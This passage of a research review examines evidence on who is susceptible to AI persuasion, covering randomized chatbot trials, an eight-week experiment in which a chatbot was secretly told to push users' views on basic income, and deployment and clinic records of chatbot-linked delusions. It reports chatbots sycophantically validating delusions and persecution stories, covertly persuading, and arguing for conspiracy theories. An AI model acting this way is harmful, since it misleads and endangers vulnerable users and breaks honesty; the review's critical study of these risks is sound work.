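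Even if the reports were accurate, it would be wrong to say that only people with the susceptible profile change. That would require everyone else not to change at all, whereas the analysis found that reported change tends to rise with certain traits. Many participants also reported change between 60 and 90 on the 100-point scale, so it was not confined to a few people.

The best evidence in Talk2AI for lasting differences between people comes from a second statistical model. Measured traits and conversation features explained 17% of the variation in reported change, and adding a separate baseline for each person raised this to 55%, so some people consistently reported more change than others with similar traits. But personal baselines raised the explained variation in how people divided the 100 euros by nearly as much, from about 6% to 43%. The consistency in reported change may therefore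 reflect how people habitually use a slider as well as how easily they change their minds.

The finding on need for cognition conflicts with another recent study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants in three experiments completed a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. An AI persuaded higher scorers more easily in each experiment, although the link was statistically reliable only in the third and in the pooled data. Of the questionnaire's parts, *low* need for cognition was most clearly linked to persuasion. McGuire's model allows for both results, because people who enjoy thinking may follow a long argument better and also find more flaws in it. They may also just be more inclined to say that a conversation affected them.

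### A randomized study of climate advertisements

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how much a message changed different kinds of people without asking them whether it did. Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, reanalyzed a field experiment with 1,600 Americans, some of whom had received online advertisements designed to convince Republicans that climate change is real. The advertisements raised by 7 percentage points the share of Republicans who said that global warming is happening, and had less effect on other people.

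Harinen and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict the answers of people who had received the advertisements and another to predict the answers of people who hadn't. The difference between the two predictions is the advertisements' predicted effect on someone with a given age, ethnicity, party and so on. The researchers then sorted a test set by predicted effect and compared the actual answers of treated and untreated people in each tenth. In the top tenth, belief was 64 points higher among people who had received the advertisements, and in the bottom tenth it was 45 points lower.

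If those numbers were right, there would be enormous differences between people that the average doesn't show. But the test set wasn't separate from the training data. The researchers first drew 1,600 entries at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and then split them into 1,280 for training and 320 for testing. A person in the test set had about a 55% chance of also being in the training set.

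This can produce large estimated effects where none exist. Suppose a woman who received the advertisements said yes. The first algorithm learns from her answer to predict that treated people with her profile will say yes, which raises her predicted effect. Her copy in the test set is then more likely to land in the top tenth, where her yes counts as evidence that the prediction was correct. The 64-point figure also looks suspicious because a group's belief can rise that much only if no more than 36% believed in global warming without the advertisements. The untreated share was at least 49% in every age and ethnic group. It may have been lower for some combinations of traits, but copied answers are a simpler explanation.

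Harinen and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions on the whole sample, which avoid this problem. The advertisements raised belief by an estimated 22 points or so among Black participants and 23 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, and had almost no effect on white participants. The estimates for people aged 45 to 54 (−6 points) and 55 to 64 (−8 points) were negative, but neither is clearly different from zero. The differences between groups are too large to dismiss easily as chance, although the researchers chose to examine age and ethnicity after their algorithm had identified them in the same data.

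Some kinds of people probably responded more than others to this campaign, but there is little sound evidence that it backfired badly with a tenth of them. Even a perfect analysis of one campaign couldn't show who is easy to persuade in general.

### Conspiracy believers who talk to a chatbot

If models could persuade only susceptible people, they should fail with people who distrust AI or are deeply attached to a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists had argued that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

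Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory, starting from the reasons participants had given. The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average.

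Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When participants in the first experiment answered again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not noticeably recovered.

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,094 participants instead of 2,190 and still report a reduction in belief of about 20%. The detailed figures here come from the original analysis and may differ slightly from the corrected ones. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and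 his students had reproduced the main result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

A tiny minority could not have produced the effect in the first experiment. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation must therefore have pushed at least 25% of people across the midpoint. If nobody else had moved, those people's ratings would have had to drop by an average of 67 points to produce the overall effect, so the conversation probably lowered many other people's ratings too.

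Costello and colleagues also used a causal forest to predict effects from people's traits. The table shows the predicted fall in belief, in points, for three groups that might seem hard to persuade.

| Group | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal trust in AI | 6.7 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Theory "extremely important" to their beliefs | 4.5 | 9.7 | 17.7 |
| Top 5% in general belief in conspiracies | 10.0 | 15.4 | 18.2 |

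People with greater trust in AI changed their views more, as Talk2AI would suggest, and so did people with greater trust in institutions. But the predicted effect was still sizable among those who trusted AI least. These predictions are subgroup averages, so some individuals may not have changed their views.

Later experiments support this reading of trust. *Just the Facts* (2026) pools randomized data from 2,594 people. Trust in AI again increased the effect, but people with low trust still moved by 10.7 points. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so trust in AI can't be necessary. Evidence mattered in *Just the Facts*, where the effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot had to persuade without facts.

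Other researchers studied beliefs closely tied to identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the dialogues reduced belief among 1,224 believers. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election. The strongest believers changed their views the most, although they also had the most room to change.

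Some believers did resist. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on an analysis of transcripts from the original experiments, in which resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory. Several dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues worry that some people's beliefs may have grown stronger without this showing in the average. That is possible, but people can argue with a chatbot and still be swayed by it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with people they had warned about its bias.

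### How much individuals changed

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined results from the chatbot that Costello and his colleagues put on a public website. After the conversation, 61% of users were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% reported no change and 17% were more certain. Individual changes spanned the whole range from −100 to +100 points.

Much of the spread in these figures could come from how people used the scale rather than from wide differences in susceptibility. Most of those who reported no change had answered 0, 50 or 100 both times. People who answered 0 never believed the theory, and some who answered 50 may have clicked through without moving the slider, which started there. The website had no control group to show how many people would have become more certain by chance, or as a joke. Its users were mostly highly educated Democrats, and about a third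 of those who finished withheld their data.

Comparing two kinds of persuasion can give better evidence about large individual changes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbot argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Neither direction consistently produced a larger average change, but arguing against the theory produced more large changes.

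Careless answers should be about equally common in two randomly assigned groups, so they probably don't explain that difference. The additional large changes were toward the truth, but false arguments also persuaded people, and those who heard them trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the corrections did. Someone who is open to good evidence may also be open to a convincing falsehood. In this experiment, telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, which protected people without anyone having to identify the susceptible ones.

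### A trait, a state or a topic

The studies so far give only modest evidence that susceptibility is a lasting trait. Questionnaire scores weakly predict who changes their mind, and trust in AI predicts it somewhat better, though perhaps only when the persuader is an AI.

Susceptibility can also change within minutes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning gave randomly selected participants some protection against a chatbot that then tried to change their views. An earlier conversation may have a similar effect. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people whom a chatbot had talked out of theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were later less receptive to theories about the second. The evidence for this later effect is much weaker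 than the evidence that the chatbot reduced belief in the first set of theories, and the effect may be limited to similar events.

Susceptibility also depends on the topic. In the original conspiracy experiments, the chatbot had less effect on people who considered their theory important to their worldview. The same person could therefore be hard to persuade on that theory but easy to persuade on others that matter little to them.

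Participants in Talk2AI kept the same topic and model each week, so someone who reported a large change every time may have been easy to persuade in general, had weak views on climate change, or liked that particular chatbot. Changing topics each week could have helped to separate general persuadability from weak views on one topic. The distinction matters for any attempt to screen users, because someone at risk of psychosis, for instance, might be no easier than anyone else to persuade about a tax but still be very vulnerable to a chatbot that confirms a belief that they are being watched.

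## Experiments over weeks of ordinary chatbot use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes, and the researchers made sure everyone in the treatment group received the message. People who use a chatbot at home choose what to talk about, so they may see a persuasive message every day or never. Over several weeks, how much someone's views change depends on exposure as well as susceptibility.

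### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what a company could achieve by secretly instructing its chatbot to promote a political view. They built their own chatbot platform and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 signed up. For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers asked those who already used another chatbot to bring over its notes on their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

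The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the stealth group, the chatbot argued against their own view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 people had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining 632 had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

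The secret instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects to everyday subjects like jobs and money. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The quiet persuasion moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes/no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the quiet persuasion was growing.

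### Why the quiet messages did so little

The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the stealth group. After five weeks it had brought up the subject with only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested topics to talk about. They did this in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

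The researchers also estimated the effect on the people the persuasion reached. With the secret instruction, the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once was 51 percentage points higher. This is less than 60 because some mentions didn't argue that side. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

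Lack of exposure therefore explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The quiet messages were also much weaker. When the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Some of the effect may also have worn off. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a quiet mention might have come weeks earlier. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions 0.17 SD further than a balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, at the final survey about nine weeks after the test ended.

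### Evidence on differences between people

People who trusted the platform before the experiment moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for people who didn't. The *p*-value for the difference was 0.38, which implies a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.13 SD. Trusting people could therefore have moved somewhat less than the others or much more.

The larger effect among the platform's heaviest users is one of 17 subgroup results. Heavy users may also have given the chatbot more chances to persuade them, so the result doesn't show that they were easier to persuade.

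To examine exposure more directly, Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment under the secret instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded.

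This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations. If every conversation had the same effect, each would have moved people by about 0.028 SD, and the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. With this sample size, the standard error of that gap is about 0.04 SD, so the experiment would probably have missed it.

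The clearest difference is between people who supported basic income at the start and those who opposed it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group moved toward the chatbot's side.

| Starting view | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (chatbot argued for it) | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Supported (chatbot argued against it) | 0.022 | 0.42 |

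Supporters moved almost twice as far as opponents in the open conversation, but apparently less than half as far over the eight weeks. One likely reason is that arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversation than arguments against it. The chatbot mentioned the policy in an average of 3.0 conversations with people it was meant to persuade in favor and 1.8 with people it was meant to persuade against. The group most open to an argument may therefore not be the group that hears it most. However, the difference between supporters and opponents over the eight weeks is small enough to be chance, and the researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data.

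### What the experiment could have missed

The small average limits how many people could have changed their views a lot. If the chatbot pushed nobody away from its side and the true average was at the top of the interval, 0.069 SD, then at most about 3.5% of people could have moved by 2 SD or more, since 3.5% of 2 SD is 0.07 SD. A 2 SD move is nearly the distance from strong opposition to mild support.

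But 3.5% of the 1,154 people in the stealth group who answered the final survey is about 40 people, and 3.5% of 100 million users would be 3.5 million. If 1% of people had moved by 2 SD, they would have raised the average by 0.02 SD, about one standard error. Much rarer cases, such as 1 person in 10,000, would probably have been absent from the sample.

The survey was also limited to detecting changes of opinion about basic income and a few other subjects. It was not designed to detect whether a user had become convinced that strangers were following them.

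Perhaps the most important limitation is that the chatbot treated everyone alike. It wasn't instructed to notice who was giving way and press them harder, and it was allowed to raise the subject only once per conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a company that quietly gives all users the same nudge, but it didn't test the effect of choosing whom to nudge.

A company that pushed harder might also lose users. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the stealth group rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages over the eight weeks.

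### How unequal exposure concentrates influence

A small share of users can account for much of the total effect even if everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and each persuasive conversation moves any user by the same 0.02 standard deviations.

| Number of users | Persuasive conversations each | Effect on each, in SD | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.02 | 38% |
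| 90 | 5 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.00 | 43% |

The average effect is only 0.047 SD, but the ten heaviest users account for 43% of the total effect. They are no easier to persuade than anyone else, as an experiment that gave everyone one conversation would show. Someone who saw only the outcomes might think they were unusually gullible.

The example assumes that the hundredth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely. If the effect instead grew with the square root of the number of conversations, the heaviest users would move by 0.2 SD each and account for about 8% of the total, still eight times their share of the population, but nobody would have changed dramatically. The degree to which heavy use can concentrate influence therefore depends on how much repeated conversations add to the effect, and the basic income experiment had too few conversations per person to settle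 this.

Exposure to political content is rare as well as unequal. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, and the share varied several-fold between platforms. Zu counts practical requests, such as help with an official form, as political, and these were far more common than statements of opinion.

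Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower category and finds that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot in April and May 2026. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of conversations about politics rose by about a fifth in states that held primary elections in May, so opportunities for political persuasion may be most common around elections.

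Personal matters are different. Many users bring up their relationships and worries themselves, which gives a chatbot opportunities to influence how they handle them.

### Assistants that remember their users

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalized relationship advice. For five days, 992 people each had a daily conversation of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions: one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one that received no information about them.

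People noticed the personalization, but it made little difference to most outcomes. Ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day with the impersonal version and at a similar rate with the others. Average closeness differed between versions by at most 0.06 points, with a standard error of about 0.13. Personalization also had no detectable effect on how intimate people found their conversations or on how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the chatbot in a final test.

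A few results do suggest an effect, though in different directions. After the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the version with memory already had different instructions, which may explain the result. Being remembered can't explain it, because that version had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. By the end of the study, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they shared had grown faster. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests.

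The researchers attribute the growing closeness mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomized only the personalization, and everyone had five conversations, so some of the rise could come from the changing daily topics or from answering the same questions repeatedly.

A longer trial also found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations mattered little. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomized whether the chatbot had this memory and whether it discussed personal matters or politics.

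Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on how engaging people found it or on their emotional health. Warmth had a larger effect. People who used the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in AI companionship in future, than people who used the colder ones, but their emotional and social health was no better.

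### From average attachment to individual users

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed over the month. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting from the chatbot rose while their enjoyment of it fell.

The researchers sorted people into four profiles according to whether their ratings of sadness and enjoyment went up or down. If both ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have fallen into each profile, so this figure doesn't mean that 23% of people became dependent.

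The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot, about one more showed the dependency profile than if they had used a cold one. The difference was one in 11 between people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one. Random drift should affect the groups equally, so the chatbots probably did change some people's trajectories. But the comparison doesn't show which people were affected or how severely.

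*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomized trial, which assigned 1,364 Americans to talk for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them or a neutral one, or to a group with no chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They didn't spend less time with other people.

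In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the affirming chatbot. When users can choose, those who like affirmation will get more of it, which is another way exposure can become unequal. Assigning the style at random removes this self-selection so that a trial can measure the style's effect.

### Heavy use and its correlations

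The best-known trial of prolonged use combines randomized comparisons with correlations, which makes it easy to misread. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

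People who used either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end than people who typed. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. People assigned personal topics were 0.06 points less dependent than those who chose their own topics, but 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale.

Even these figures don't rest on randomization alone, because the analysis adjusts for how long people talked each day. The voices made people talk longer, 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Adjusting for time may therefore make the voices look better than they were overall.

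The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, with most people near the low end. Heavier users finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more.

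The same problem affects the traits that Fang and colleagues linked to bad outcomes. People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but the survey measured trust at the end, so the trust could have resulted from the dependence. People prone to strong attachments became lonelier, but without a group that used no chatbot, the study can't show whether they would have become lonelier anyway.

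A companion study of real use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. This is direct evidence that emotional exposure is concentrated, but it does not show that these users are more susceptible or that the chatbot harmed them.

Following people for longer doesn't solve the problem of self-selection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being. The researchers tried to correct statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but people had still chosen how much to use the service.

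A trial could separate cause from correlation by randomizing how much people use a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues came close with a second study, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. When offered a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, people who had used it all month had twice the odds of doing so as people who had used it once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this difference may partly reflect who took part in each.

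## Records from deployed chatbots and clinics

A trial with one or two thousand participants will include few people, if any, who become delusional while using a chatbot. Companies can search the conversations of millions of users, and hospitals can search the notes of hundreds of thousands of patients, so their records contain such people. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use a chatbot, so the records don't show whether they would have become delusional without one.

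### How a chatbot can reinforce a belief

A chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief just by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that these ratings can reward agreement over accuracy.

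Psychiatrists call a delusion that two people share a *folie à deux*. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. A user mentions a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced and elaborates, and the chatbot validates the elaboration. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement influences what it writes next.

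Most people who receive flattering answers don't become delusional. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. If so, a chatbot that is harmless for most people could be dangerous for a few.

Tests show that chatbots often supply the validation. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages containing signs of psychosis. All three gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at high rates, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, although GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use.

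*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a larger audit that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, and the chatbots sometimes reinforced harmful patterns of thinking. Neither test involved real users, so neither could measure whether the chatbots' answers made anyone more delusional.

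### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and the same share have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users fall into more than one category. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% would be roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.2 million.

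OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. Its system can't catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms, and when a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 people who have the condition and about 1,000 who don't. Counting every flag as a real case would give a rate of 0.11%, when the true rate is 0.01%.

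The true rate could be lower or higher than the reported one. If a system flags 0.07% of users, it might be catching 80% of real cases and wrongly flagging 0.05% of other users, which would make the true rate 0.025%. Or it might raise no false alarms but miss half the real cases, which would make the true rate 0.14%.

Even a perfect count would include many people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. If 3 adults in 1,000 have a psychotic illness, a common estimate for schizophrenia alone, about 0.3% of users would have one even if chatbots affected nobody. In that case, the 0.07% whose messages looked like an emergency in a given week would be less than a quarter of the users with a psychotic illness.

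OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. On more than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations, the new version met the company's standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. These figures describe ChatGPT's answers, while the 0.07% describes what users write, so it could stay the same whether the answers were perfect or were making people worse.

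### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate both sides of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They rated whether each conversation could lead users to form distorted beliefs, or to hand over their moral judgments or decisions that depend on their values.

Reality distortion potential, the first of these risks, was the most common at the severe level, but occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude validated users' stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity with emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". Users were severely vulnerable more often, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

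Sharma and colleagues could usually identify only potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do. They did find some evidence of actual harm. Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers also rated what they call amplifying factors, such as vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant and dependence on it. As these factors became more severe, both the potential for harm and signs of actual harm became more common, mostly steadily. This would be expected if chatbots mostly harm people who are already struggling. But the researchers rated the factors and the harm from the same transcript. A man who writes that his neighbors are plotting against him may count as both vulnerable and at risk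 of a distorted belief, so overlap between the ratings could explain part of the association.

The study also can't show whether the severe conversations came from a few users or many, because privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts. If 1,000 people have 20 conversations each and 10 of the 20,000 are severe, the rate is 1 in 2,000 whether ten people had one severe conversation each or one person had all ten.

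### Higher approval for riskier conversations

Claude users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate set of conversations with such feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher approval rate than the baseline. This is a problem for any company that trains its models on immediate approval.

The finding doesn't show that most users prefer to have their beliefs distorted. Few people rate responses, and those who do may be unusual. Users also give their approval immediately, whereas those who regretted sending messages Claude wrote discovered the problem later. Sharma and colleagues consider it possible, though, that many people do want to defer to an assistant.

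In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to these models, because the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed and users may have come to trust AI more.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

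Hospital notes are better evidence of illness than an automated reading of a chat because a clinician has examined the patient. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center decided to search their notes after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups.

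| Group | Patients | Share in their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 61% |
| AI in a delusion, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Unrelated chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 18% |

The 28 patients in the first row are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, or about 1 in 7,700. This is probably an undercount, since a doctor's note mentions a chatbot only if the doctor asks or the patient brings it up. The denominator also includes people with depression, anxiety and other conditions. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those patients would be 0.26%, twenty times as high.

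The high share of first episodes is the study's most informative result because it comes with comparison groups. Youth doesn't easily explain it, since the patients with unrelated chatbot use were about the same age (a median of 29, compared with 27.5). The groups also didn't differ significantly in earlier hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. But the groups are small, and with 28 patients, the 61% share has a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 76%. Doctors may also search harder for an explanation when a patient has a first episode, and so be more likely to write that a chatbot made things worse.

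Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will discuss strange experiences at any hour and may offer an explanation before a doctor does. If Sheffield is right, these patients are vulnerable because of their stage of illness rather than a lasting trait, so a personality questionnaire given a year earlier might have missed them.

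Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's part in each of the 28 cases. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients (64%), become the focus of the delusion in 6, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. One case fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in a first episode, meaning that they were seeking or receiving care for psychosis for the first time, though their symptoms may have begun well before. In at least 14 of these 17, the researchers didn't think the chatbot had started the episode.

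Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a record of sycophancy, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so if the cases were spread evenly over time, about 16 would have come after it. Growing use of chatbots and growing awareness among doctors could account for the eight additional cases.

### Why clinics might not notice

Other clinicians have seen little of this. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard teaching hospital, read about the phenomenon in the news and expected a wave of patients that never came.

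That is good evidence against an epidemic but weak evidence against a smaller effect that would still matter. Suppose a region of 1.4 million people normally has 420 new cases of psychosis a year (30 per 100,000 residents), and chatbots raise that by a tenth. The region would have 42 extra cases, but chance alone makes the total differ by about 30 from one year to the next, so nobody working in a single clinic would notice the increase. The same increase among 800 million users would be 24,000 extra cases a year.

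Danish researchers searched the records of a region of just that size and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). PsyPost's *AI and mental health* gives the number of patients searched as nearly 54,000, so the rate is about 0.07%, five times the rate at Vanderbilt. The Danish study counted any harm to mental health, including self-harm, so its higher rate doesn't mean that Danish patients are more vulnerable.

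### Rates that can't be compared

The Danish figure happens to match OpenAI's 0.07%, but one is a share of psychiatric patients and the other a share of ChatGPT's weekly users. Bergson and colleagues make a similar comparison when they write that their 0.013% of patients "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. Their figure is less than a fifth of OpenAI's figure for users, and though it is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, that is a share of messages.

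| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Heightened attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for reality distortion | Conversations | Under 0.1% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe user vulnerability | Conversations | About 0.33% |
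| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Mental health patients over about three years | 0.013% |

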